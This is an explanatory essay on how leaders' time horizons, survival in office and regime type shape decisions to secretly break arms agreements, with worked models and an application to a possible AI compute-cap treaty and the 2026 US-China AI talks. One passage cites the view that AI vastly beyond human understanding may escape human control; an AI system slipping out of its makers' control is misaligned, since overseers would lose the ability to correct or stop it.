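# Leaders' time horizons, regime type and the decision to violate arms agreements

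## Who decides to break an arms agreement, and what they weigh

An arms agreement is a promise between governments to limit, give up or never build certain weapons. Governments have made such promises about battleships, missiles, nuclear warheads and biological weapons, and some have secretly broken them. The decision to do so rests with a political leader, or with a leader and a few others, and leaders lose office, retire and die. Both the gain from cheating and the punishment for it may arrive after that. Whether an agreement holds can therefore depend on the leader's time horizon, which is how far ahead he or she counts costs and benefits. (AI researchers use the same phrase for something unrelated, the length of task that a model can complete.)

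### Comply, withdraw or cheat

A government that has joined an arms agreement can comply, withdraw openly, or stay in and secretly build the forbidden weapon. Building in secret is a violation, meaning a breach by a state that the agreement still binds. A state that withdraws lawfully or pursues a weapon that no treaty forbids it to have does not commit a violation.

Treaties are often easier to leave than their formality suggests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of a group of arms and environmental treaties. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty; they mostly regulate how one dissatisfied member may leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, let a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events that led it to leave. For treaties with no exit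 clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal if every party consents, if the parties originally meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Exit clauses in arms agreements usually contain a notice period, which the other members can use to start programmes of their own. A government that cheats gives no notice, and its rivals go on restraining themselves for as long as the secret lasts. This is most of the advantage of cheating over withdrawal, and it explains why a leader who could lawfully leave might still prefer to stay in and lie. A withdrawal may also be disputed. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, but Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

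A government considering a violation weighs what it would gain if the forbidden programme succeeded against what it would lose if caught, including sanctions, lost cooperation and whatever the rival does in response. The decision also depends on which would come first. Suppose a secret programme needs six years. If inspectors find it in year two, the violator suffers the penalty and has gained nothing to offset it. If they find it in year seven, the weapon already works, and a government with a working weapon is harder to punish. The detection probability that matters to a would-be violator is therefore the chance that others discover the violation in time to respond.

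The benefits of compliance also come over time, and how soon they come depends on why the government signed. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, sorts the motives for arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that they can work on different timescales. Advocates of disarmament expect the benefits to come slowly, as the interests that profit from military spending lose influence. Those who seek stability want an immediate and permanent fix to a dangerous kind of weapon. Governments that seek advantage use a treaty to constrain a rival. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan. According to the essay, all the signatories sought advantage within the agreed limits, while Germany and Japan also sought it by cheating. A leader who thinks a treaty mainly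 serves someone else's advantage presumably places little value on its survival, whatever his time horizon, which is one reason to be careful about blaming a violation on short-sightedness.

### Why the state and the leader can answer differently

A leader's interests can differ from the country's, and the shorthand "the state decided to cheat" hides this difference. Treaties bind a country under its next government as well as its present one, and sanctions can outlast the leader who provoked them. A leader may weigh only some of these consequences, although all of them affect the country.

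A president with three years left in office might have generals who want a banned missile. Approving it in secret would placate them at once, and the president expects foreign intelligence services to take about six years to find it, by which time a successor would face the sanctions. The president would therefore benefit from a decision that harms the country. A short time horizon can also lead a leader to reject a programme that would help the country. If the programme carries some political risk now and would make the country safer in fifteen years, a leader who will be gone in three may see no reason to pursue it.

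This argument does not hold if leaders care about their country's future as much as their own, or if they expect their party, children or reputation to suffer the consequences after they leave office. Some surely do care that much, but it requires only that many leaders give extra weight to what happens while they are in charge.

### Discounting, and four reasons for it

Discounting means giving less weight to a harm or benefit because it lies in the future. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives today to a harm or benefit one year away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty or prize of 100 units that arrives in five years counts today as 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59.

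At least four reasons could explain why a leader acts as though the future hardly matters, and an outsider who sees only the behaviour will struggle to tell them apart.

Impatience is the most familiar reason people give less weight to the future. Some people want good things sooner and bad things later, even when they are certain to be around for both.

A leader's risk of losing office depends on the leader's position and has little to do with temperament. Even a patient politician who expects to lose the next election has reason to ignore a penalty due after it. The survival rate in office is the chance that a leader who holds office this year still holds it next year. For a leader who counts only what happens while in office, the effective discount factor is the discount factor multiplied by this survival rate. But the consequences for a leader do not always end with the loss of office,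 so much also depends on the fate after office, which may be retirement, exile, prison or death. A leader who expects a comfortable retirement can leave the penalty to a successor. For a leader who expects to be executed, anything that makes losing power more likely, including a failed secret programme, is very dangerous.

Mortality can shorten a ruler's time horizon even when his hold on office is secure. An eighty-year-old may not expect to live to see the tenth year of a weapons programme. Death also ends his personal exposure to punishment, because no court can try him and no successor can exile him afterwards. He may still care how people will remember him, which could push him towards caution or towards a last grand project.

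Finally, the leader may doubt that anyone will ever impose the penalty. This is a judgment about probability, and it would apply even to a penalty due tomorrow. But the doubt grows with delay, because in the meantime allies may quarrel, evidence may go stale, and the offended government may lose an election.

The distinction matters for treaty design because better inspections make detection more likely, which helps deter a leader who doubts that a penalty will come. They do much less to deter a leader who fully expects a penalty but also expects to have left office by then, unless they lead to discovery while he is still in office. A government will probably choose the wrong remedy if it thinks a leader is impatient when he actually doubts the penalty.

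### Four kinds of regime

How secure leaders are, and who can stop them, depends on the political system. A sorting into four kinds is enough for most purposes.

In a democracy, voters can remove the leader at regular elections, a legislature and courts can often obstruct him between elections, and a defeated leader usually retires in safety. In a party-based autocracy, a ruling party controls the main appointments, and its senior figures can, at least in principle, replace the leader and carry on without him. The Soviet leadership replaced Nikita Khrushchev this way in 1964. In a military regime, officers govern as a group, and the general at the top depends on colleagues who command troops. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments and policy, and no party or military body can reliably restrain him. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a standard example. A government's formal structure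 does not always match how it works. Stalin headed a ruling party, but his rule was personalist in practice because he could replace any of his subordinates and they knew it.

In public debate, people often divide governments only into democracies and autocracies, and expect autocrats to take the longer view because they need not face voters. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed with two colleagues, provides a reasonable basis for a similar view. It describes a political system by the size of the winning coalition (the people whose support the leader needs) relative to the selectorate (everyone with some say in choosing the leader). A leader is safest when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because supporters who waver can be replaced and lose their privileges. On this account, a typical autocrat should stay in power longer than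 a typical elected leader.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small coalition often do not owe their positions to the leader. They have seniority, expertise or an independent base of power that they can expect to keep when he goes. If she is right, a general in a junta can help depose the president and remain a general, so a leader surrounded by such people has to consider how they will judge him. An associate of a personalist ruler has far less of this independent standing. An average across all autocracies therefore describes neither leaders whose colleagues can dismiss them nor leaders who can be removed only by force.

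The two-way split also fails to separate whether a leader wants to cheat from whether anyone around him could refuse. A party-based autocracy might have a long horizon because the party expects to outlive its chairman. A personalist ruler might have a long horizon because he expects to rule until he dies, or a very short one because he expects a coup. In either case, nobody around him has much power to refuse.

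### What an AI treaty would restrict

A treaty limiting advanced AI would probably restrict computing power. Developers make an AI model in a training run, a long computation in which many specialised chips process data. Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used in training. The cap would slow development but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve models trained within it. Members could raise the cap in steps once they judged it safe. A member would violate the agreement by exceeding the cap in a training run, perhaps in an undeclared data centre or under a false description in a declared one.

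Some proposals would have the members collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a violator by withholding a key. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that no such mechanism exists. Violators would then face only minor material consequences, and the main reason to comply would be to protect their reputation. Reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which Finke regards as uncertain. A country that expects to win outright by cheating may not expect to need a good reputation afterwards.

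Leaders also weigh what they could gain by breaking an agreement. Finke takes a cautious, economic view of the gain from AI, assuming that governments would expect unrestricted development to produce a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. The gain could be more dramatic if AI systems speed up the making of their successors. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Hong Kong that this process had already begun, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. If a small lead lets its owner improve faster than everyone else, the lead grows, and at some point rivals could no longer restore the balance whatever they did. Extra battleships never offered such a lead, because the other side could always build more.

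Nobody has observed a decisive lead of this kind, and measured leads are short. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. If rivals keep catching up at that pace, cheating would bring an advantage of only a few months. If leads compound, the gain could be larger than anything at stake in earlier arms treaties. The evidence does not yet settle which is right, and a leader's own guess may matter more to the decision than the truth. Winning such a lead might also harm the winner. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued on the same day that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its makers align it perfectly. A leader who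 believed them would see much less to gain from an illicit training run.

### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty of this kind exists, so no government has broken one. The United States and China are discussing narrower measures. According to the White House account carried in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's account, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), adds a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next round was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which draws on people close to the Chinese negotiators, listed the likely topics as grading risks, reporting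 incidents and bringing in more countries, but did not include limits on computing power.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no further details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It would also be hard to say what would count as a violation of the understanding.

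Neither side shows much interest in a cap. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told the Hong Kong forum that development comes before everything else. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, the two countries rely heavily on their leaders' personal relationship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance ends when either man leaves office.

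Evidence about how leaders would treat an AI treaty therefore has to come from other fields: older treaties, wars, nuclear and biological programmes, and experiments in which people weigh delayed harms. These are imperfect comparisons, and timing is one of the biggest differences. Secret nuclear programmes have often taken longer than a leader's term. Finke, working out how much notice a member should give before leaving an AI agreement, found that one frontier data centre had been built in about four months and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site was twelve months. A leader with two years left could order such a data centre and still be in office when the training run finished.

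## A model of cheating by a leader who may lose office

A small model shows how the timing of the prize and the penalties combines with a leader's chance of still being in office when each arrives. Its assumptions are easy to relax afterwards.

### The basic calculation

The model assumes a leader who cares only about what happens while he is in office. If b is his yearly discount factor and s is his yearly survival rate, his effective discount factor is b × s, and he weights an event t years away by (b × s)ᵗ. If b is 0.97 and s is 0.90, the effective factor is 0.873, and most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the risk of losing office.

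The leader cheats if the weighted prize is larger than the detection probability multiplied by the weighted sum of the penalties. Suppose the detection probability is 0.5, and detection brings a penalty of 1 unit a year for ten years. The units are arbitrary because only the size of the prize relative to a year of penalty matters.

The table gives the smallest prize for which each of three equally patient decision-makers (b = 0.97) would cheat. One is certain to stay in office. The others have survival rates of 0.90 and 0.75, which give them on average about nine and three more years in office.

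| Decision-maker | Effective discount factor | Prize in year 3, penalties in years 5 to 14 | Prize in year 8, penalties in years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay | 0.970 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Survival rate 0.90 | 0.873 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Survival rate 0.75 | 0.728 | 0.9 | 16.3 |

The figure for the leader with a survival rate of 0.90 and the early prize is 2.2, which is the expected weight of the penalties divided by the weight of the prize. A prize in year 3 has a weight of 0.873³, or 0.665. The weights of the ten penalties fall from 0.507 in year 5 to 0.149 in year 14 and add up to 2.97. The leader has an even chance of suffering them, so their expected weight is 1.48.

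Insecurity makes cheating more attractive when the prize comes before the penalty and less attractive when it comes after. With the early prize, a leader with a survival rate of 0.75 has a 42 per cent chance of being in office for the prize in year 3 but only a 24 per cent chance of being there for a penalty in year 5, so he will cheat for a prize worth less than one year's penalty. With the late prize, he has a 75 per cent chance of being in office for the first penalty and a 10 per cent chance of being there for the prize. If the prize came in year 8 and was worth 6 units, only a leader who was certain to stay in office would cheat for it.

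In the model, the leader gets the prize even if someone discovers the programme. If discovery stopped the programme, he would have only an even chance of getting the prize, so every figure in the table would double. The comparison between leaders would stay the same.

The result does change if cheating brings a lasting advantage rather than a single gain. Suppose the advantage begins in year 3 and is worth the same amount every year after that, with penalties still running from year 5 to year 14. The leader who is certain to stay in office would cheat for 0.12 units a year, while the leaders with survival rates of 0.90 and 0.75 would need 0.28 and 0.25. The secure leader needs less because he, unlike the other two, expects to enjoy the advantage long after the penalties have ended. An advantage that starts early and lasts can therefore tempt a secure leader more than an insecure one.

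### Leaders who care what happens after they leave

The model can include a leader's concern for party, family or country by giving events after his departure a fraction of the weight they would have had if he had stayed. If that fraction is one half, the smallest prize worth cheating for rises from 0.9 to 3.2 for the leader with a survival rate of 0.75 when the prize is early, and falls from 16.3 to 6.4 when it is late. Both figures move towards those of a leader certain to stay. Concern for the future therefore makes him less willing to cheat for a quick gain and more willing to start a slow programme that a successor will finish.

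The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith have tried both assumptions. In the simpler model in *Punishing the Prince* (2008), leaders who lose office become ordinary citizens and still share in the country's gains and losses. In a more elaborate version, leaders give no weight to what happens after they leave, and McGillivray and Smith say that their results do not depend on this choice. The assumption matters much more when the prize and the penalties fall years apart, as they do in the table.

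It also matters whether the penalty ends when the leader leaves office. McGillivray and Smith call such a penalty a leader-specific punishment. Their example is King Hussein of Jordan, who sided with Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Most Arab states cut off their economic support for Jordan and renewed it after Hussein's death in 1999, although his son gave few signs of changing policy.

A leader who cares about his country is less deterred by penalties that will end when he leaves office. The leader in the earlier example has a survival rate of 0.75 and gives half weight to what happens after he leaves. He would cheat for an early prize of about 0.6 units instead of 3.2 if the prize (such as a weapon) still benefited the country after his departure but the penalties (such as sanctions) stopped.

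### Present bias

The model so far discounts every year at the same rate. People with a present bias discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Hyperbolic discounting represents this by giving an event t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means greater impatience. If k is 0.25, delaying an event from today to next year reduces its weight by 20 per cent, but delaying it from ten years away to eleven reduces its weight by only about 7 per cent.

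A leader who discounts this way can change his mind about a treaty even when nothing but the date has changed. Suppose that cheating on a certain date would bring a prize of 6 units at once and an expected penalty of 8 units three years later. Ten years before that date, the prize counts as 6 × 0.286, or 1.7, and the penalty as 8 × 0.235, or 1.9, so he intends to comply. On the date itself, the prize counts as 6 and the penalty as 8 × 0.571, or 4.6, so he cheats. A leader with a constant discount factor would not reverse himself, because the prize and the penalty would gain weight in equal proportion as the date approached.

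Such a leader could sign an agreement in good faith and break it later. An agreement that makes every way of gaining the prize slow would help him keep to his original intention, because he would always be choosing between a distant prize and a slightly more distant penalty. It would do little to stop a patient leader who expects to lose office before the penalty arrives.

The hyperbolic weight becomes sᵗ/(1 + kt) once it includes the chance of losing office. Economists often use a simpler version of present bias, which keeps the constant discount factor and multiplies everything in the future by one extra fraction, say 0.7. Nothing in the table arrives today, so this fraction reduces the prize and the penalties by the same proportion and leaves every figure unchanged. It matters only when cheating has some immediate effect. The bias favours cheating if approving a programme would placate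 restless generals today, but discourages it if the programme would take money today from something popular.

### When cheating changes the leader's chance of staying in office

A leader's survival can also depend on whether he cheats. In an earlier article, *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), McGillivray and Smith worked out one way this might happen. They start from the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which two governments choose in every period whether to cooperate or cheat. A government receives 4 if it cheats a partner who cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat, and 1 if it cooperates while the other cheats.

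Suppose each government permanently stops cooperating once the other has cheated. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − b). Cheating is worth 4 now and 2 in every later period, or 4 + 2b/(1 − b) in total. Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating only if b is at least 1/2.

Now suppose that a government that has been cheated refuses to deal with the leader responsible but will deal with his successor. The citizens of the cheating country can then restore cooperation by replacing him, which raises their payoff from 2 to 3 a period. They will do so if the loss they would bear in removing him is at most b/(1 − b), which is 9 units when b is 0.9. A leader whose removal falls within this limit will lose office if he cheats. If each period in office is worth 10 units to him, he will keep the agreement as long as b is at least 1/11. If the loss would exceed the limit, he stays in office after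 cheating, and b must again be at least 1/2 for him to keep the agreement. The lower threshold also applies only if the citizens of both countries can replace their leaders within the limit.

If citizens would lose less by removing their leader than the 1 unit gained by cheating, they would like him to cheat and would then dismiss him to restore good relations. He refuses because he wants to keep his job, and his refusal protects the agreement.

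In the book, McGillivray and Smith let the temptation to cheat change from period to period and add a chance that a leader dies or loses office for an unrelated reason. The leader again discounts the future by a discount factor multiplied by a survival probability. Each leader has a cut-off and cheats when the temptation rises above it. The cut-off is higher for a leader whom citizens can easily replace, but he will still cheat if the temptation is large enough. In the original game, if the gain from cheating rose from 4 to 10 for a single period, an easily replaced leader would need a discount factor of at least 7/17, or about 0.41, to resist it, and a leader whom nobody could remove would need at least 7/8.

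The simple version also assumes that everyone sees the cheating, which is a serious weakness in a model of secret weapons programmes. If the other side notices only half of all cheating, the easily replaced leader needs a discount factor of at least 1/6 to comply, rather than 1/11. If it notices only a tenth, he needs 1/2. The hard-to-remove leader would need about 0.67 at the first detection rate and 0.91 at the second. Accountability still helps, but it cannot make up for very poor inspection unless the leader is also fairly patient.

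This is consistent with the table, because "insecure" can mean two things. A leader may be likely to lose office if he cheats, which gives him a reason to comply, or likely to lose it whatever he does, which leaves him with less to lose by cheating. Elected leaders often face both risks, but a president in his last permitted term faces almost no electoral threat, since he will leave anyway.

In the worked example, suppose each year in office is worth 5 units to a leader, and that if he is caught in year 5, he loses office at once and somebody else bears the sanctions. With the early prize, a leader whose survival rate would otherwise be 0.90 would need about 15 units to cheat, and one whose rate would be 0.75 would need about 4.9. Both need a much larger prize than in the table, but the threat of dismissal deters the second leader less because he did not expect to stay in office long.

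Success may also help a leader stay in power. If a working weapon in year 3 would raise the weaker leader's survival rate from 0.75 to 0.90 from then on, the extra time in office would be worth about 21 units to him, far more than the 4.9 he needs. A leader who expects prison or death on losing office has even more at stake.

### Secure autocrats and stationary bandits

The idea that secure autocrats take a long view owes much to the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) began by asking why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and moved on. He argued that a roving bandit takes everything because he will not be there to benefit from whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit expects to tax the same people next year, so he leaves them enough to give them a reason to produce, and he protects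 them from other thieves.

This depends on the ruler expecting to last. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over the year is less than its total value, and by repudiating his debts. In the extreme case he behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought many autocrats had short horizons at least some of the time, partly because a ruler with absolute power cannot also have an independent body beneath him to choose his successor. But a king who expects his son to succeed him has a reason to plan beyond his own reign.

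An arms agreement resembles one of these long-lived assets. It yields a modest benefit each year for as long as it lasts, and a leader who breaks it gives up those future benefits for an earlier gain. By Olson's reasoning, an insecure autocrat is most likely to make this trade, while a secure one will prefer to keep the agreement. But this holds only if cheating brings a quick gain. A secret weapons programme may be a long-term investment, and a ruler patient enough to protect farms and factories could also be patient enough to spend fifteen years on a bomb.

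Olson's argument also suggests that regime type affects how much of the penalty a ruler feels. An autocrat who collects a third of national income in tax loses one dollar when sanctions reduce that income by three. Olson contrasts him with a ruling majority that collects the same tax and also earns a third of national income in the market, so it would lose two dollars. If an elected leader represents such a majority faithfully, the same sanctions count twice as heavily for him as for the autocrat, even if both expect to be in office for the same number of years.

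Olson suspected that democratic leaders have perhaps even shorter time horizons than the typical autocrat. In his account, the legal system of a secure democracy still protects contracts after the politicians have gone, while no judge can hold an autocrat to a promise. This offers some reassurance to a foreign government that signs a treaty with a democracy, but a court cannot easily enforce a treaty against a violation it does not know about.

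Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and doubts that this describes rulers such as Stalin and Mao. The objection is serious because both men held power for decades. If security were enough to make a ruler careful with his country's wealth, they should have been among the most careful. Security may lengthen a ruler's horizon, but we can infer little from it about what he wants. Olson himself wrote that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetites for military power, prestige and larger territories. A ruler with these appetites would value a forbidden weapon highly, and a long horizon would let him wait for it.

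### What a leader's supporters want from a treaty

Selectorate theory, which classifies governments by how many supporters the leader needs, adds an explanation of whose losses matter to him. Leaders reward supporters with public goods, such as peace or a sound currency, which benefit everyone, and with private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, which go only to people they choose. A leader who needs only a few supporters can keep them cheaply with private goods, but one who needs millions has to rely more on public goods.

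The benefits of an arms agreement are mostly public, since everyone gains from a lower risk of war and from the trade that good relations allow. A secret weapons programme produces private goods during development, including budgets for officers and posts for scientists, even if the weapon never works. Such a programme may therefore suit a leader with a small coalition years before it could benefit the country.

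Sanctions are also easier for him to bear. Suppose they cost every citizen 100 dollars a year. A leader who depends on 1,000 people can compensate all of them for 100,000 dollars, while one who depends on five million people would need 500 million. The country suffers the same loss in both cases, but the first leader can avoid almost all of his own share. In the basic model, a small coalition lowers the penalty that the leader counts in every year, so a smaller prize is enough to make cheating worthwhile, whether the prize comes early or late.

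McGillivray and Smith use this theory, which Smith helped to develop, to identify which leaders are hard to remove. They predict that leaders with small coalitions are more likely to cheat on international agreements than leaders with large ones. Their reasoning is sound if supporters care only about what the leader gives them, but weaker if Weeks is right about supporters' independence, because a general who will outlast his leader has a longer time horizon and may have to live with sanctions that the leader escapes.

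*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2024) extends the theory to leaders who learn only gradually which supporters they like and trust. A new leader takes help from anyone who offers it, and his backers know that he may soon discard them. About a year after consolidating power, Kim Jong Un removed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, who had helped him gain it. Supporters who survive these early purges can expect to keep their privileges, so they defend the leader more firmly and he can spend less on keeping them loyal. The model predicts that the risk of removal falls with time in office. The paper also finds empirically that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay, although this effect is small compared with the differences between political systems.

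If that is right, assuming a constant survival rate gives the wrong time horizon for a new leader. Suppose his survival rate is 0.75 in the first year, rises by 0.05 a year until it reaches 0.95, and then stays there. He has about a 37 per cent chance of being in office at the end of year 8, compared with 10 per cent if the rate stayed at 0.75. A slow programme looks much more worthwhile to him than the table suggests. Once he is secure, he may also have less reason to worry about sanctions that fall on the public.

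## Why a longer horizon can also favour cheating

The usual case for trusting patient leaders comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he studied the repeated prisoners' dilemma and found that the two sides can cooperate if they expect to meet again and each answers cheating with cheating. He called the weight of those later meetings the shadow of the future. The greater that weight, the more a cheat gives up for one quick gain. Two superpowers could leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that the other could shoot back.

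Arms agreements differ from this game in several ways, and some of the differences turn patience into a reason to cheat.

### Patience and hard bargaining

Governments have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep or break it. Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models both steps. Two governments must choose between two versions of a deal. Each prefers a different one, and both are worse off the longer they disagree, so each waits for the other to give in. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each side can respond to a violation only after a delay.

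The enforcement step supports Axelrod. Let z be what the agreement is worth to a government each year, a what the government gets each year while cheating undetected, and c what it loses each year after the agreement collapses. If r is the yearly discount rate (higher for less patient leaders) and Δ is the delay in years, complying pays as long as

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

The bargaining step works against a leader who discounts little. Winning a version of the deal that is better by 1 unit a year is worth 1/r units in total, which is a large sum for him. The table applies both results to the three leaders from the earlier model, with z at 0.5, a at 2 and c at 1 for the delay. The last column uses the higher costs of disagreement from one of Fearon's examples and assumes that both governments have the same kind of leader and do not settle at once.

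| Decision-maker | Discount rate | Longest delay at which he complies | Value of terms better by 1 unit a year | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay | 0.03 | 23 years | 33 | 3.3 years |
| Survival rate 0.90 | 0.14 | 5 years | 7 | 9 months |
| Survival rate 0.75 | 0.32 | 2 years | 3 | 4 months |

Fearon does not claim that patience causes cheating, but his model suggests one way it could. When neither government knows how much the other suffers without an agreement, the one that suffers less holds out longer and gets the terms it wants. Holding out violates nothing, but a leader who expects the members to renegotiate could start a secret weapons programme to strengthen his bargaining position, because the programme would make a breakdown in talks easier to bear. A leader with a longer horizon would gain more from doing this because he would benefit from the better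 terms for longer.

The early Cold War is Fearon's main case. Until the late 1980s, neither Washington nor Moscow worried much that the other was too impatient or unstable to keep a deal, so by Axelrod's reasoning cooperation should have been easy. Monitoring was one obstacle, because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections and satellites could not yet replace them. But in June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He was prepared to pay for an arms race in the hope of better terms later. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon uses, concludes instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could conceive of, in which case their patience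 explains very little.

The bargaining result depends on compromise being difficult. In standard bargaining models, governments that know each other's interests and can propose any compromise between the two versions agree at once, however patient they are. Long delays can occur again when each side is unsure what the other would accept, but Fearon acknowledges that the theory gives no clear prediction in that case.

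His model also suggests that records of compliance may mislead. Governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they could not enforce, and those that do negotiate may promise only what they expect to deliver. If patient leaders have broken few agreements, it may be because they avoided the ones they would have been tempted to break.

### When the advantage lasts

In Axelrod's game the victim can always retaliate, so a patient cheat ends up worse off than if he had complied. Fearon notes an exception in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can weaken its opponents so badly that they can no longer punish it. A sufficiently powerful weapon might likewise leave a rival country unable to punish the cheat.

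In McGillivray and Smith's prisoners' dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 a year. Suppose that a government can build weapons secretly while still enjoying the benefits of the agreement, but that the programme lowers its payoff to 2 a year for six years. After that, it has a permanent lead worth 4 a year. If b is the leader's effective discount factor, the programme is worth starting when b⁶ is at least 1/2, so b must be at least 0.89. Patience therefore favours cheating here, although it favoured compliance in the original game. The leader who is certain to stay in office, with a discount factor of 0.97, would start the programme. The leaders with survival rates of 0.90 and 0.75 would not, because their effective discount factors are below 0.89.

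This holds only if the lead is permanent or close to it. Suppose instead that the rival eventually catches up, and that both governments then receive 2 a year indefinitely because the agreement has collapsed. The secure leader would need a lead of about 30 years to justify the programme. Shortening the programme from six years to one would reduce this only to about 24 years, because he still gives weight to all the later years without an agreement. Less secure leaders give those years little weight, so with a one-year programme, a lead of about six years would be enough for the leader with a survival rate of 0.90, and about four for the leader with a survival rate of 0.75.

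A secure leader therefore has more reason to cheat when the programme is slow but its result is permanent, and an insecure leader when the programme is quick, even if its result fades. At these payoffs, a seven-month lead, Finke's estimate of the American margin over China in AI, would not persuade any of the three leaders to cheat. A leader who believed that this lead would grow into permanent superiority might well be persuaded, and the belief would matter more if he were more secure.

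The calculation also assumes that the rival waits. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks to the fact that a government about to become much stronger cannot commit itself to using its new strength with restraint, so a rival that sees the shift coming may prefer to fight first. If the rival is likely to discover the programme and attack before it is finished, a secure leader risks losing many years in office by cheating.

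### What happens to leaders who fall

These calculations omit what happens to leaders after they lose office, which some leaders fear most. Leaders can lose power through ill health, by regular means such as an election, or by irregular means such as a coup. Goemans (2008) argues in *Which Way Out?* that how leaders lose office significantly affects what happens to them next. A leader who expects a coup may have little time left in office but still be concerned about the long imprisonment that could follow.

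Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans put this concern into a model of war in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). A leader in their model can avoid a war by making concessions to a foreign rival. He is more willing to concede when the outcome has little effect on his hold on office, and when losing office would do him little personal harm, for example because he could retire quietly. An autocrat who might not survive a humiliating concession has reason to hold out for more, even at the risk of war.

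Compliance with an arms agreement can look like a concession, especially when the agreement leaves a rival ahead, so the same pressure could push a vulnerable autocrat towards a secret programme. This extension assumes that the people who might overthrow him care about the agreement and blame him for its terms. If they care mainly about their salaries, he can comply at little risk.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied a related problem, in which a head of state knows much more than the public about a foreign intervention. A leader whose war is going badly may continue it after a well-informed public would have ended it. He would lose office anyway if he were defeated, and a late victory might let him keep it.

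A failing autocrat could see a forbidden weapon in the same way. Suppose he values staying in power at 100 and prison at 0. His chance of staying in power is 20 per cent if he complies and 30 per cent if he starts a secret programme. Complying has an expected value of 20 and cheating has an expected value of 30, so he cheats.

An elected leader who faces the same odds but expects a retirement worth 50 gets 60 from complying. If a failed programme would leave him disgraced or on trial, an outcome worth 10, cheating is worth 37 and he complies. But if he could retire just as comfortably after being caught, cheating would be worth 65 and he would cheat too.

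The autocrat cheats because he already expects to fall and because failure cannot make his fate any worse. A harsh fate alone would not lead him to gamble. If he had a 95 per cent chance of surviving without cheating, he would cheat only if the programme had at least a 95 per cent chance of success, and the prospect of prison would make him cautious. A weapon that takes six years to build also cannot save a leader who expects a coup next spring, although the contracts and promotions that come with the programme might.

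### Elections and successors

A leader can pass the penalty on to a successor only if the violation stays secret until the leader leaves office. Turnover on the other side also matters, because a government that expects its partner to elect an opponent of the agreement has less future cooperation to lose by cheating now.

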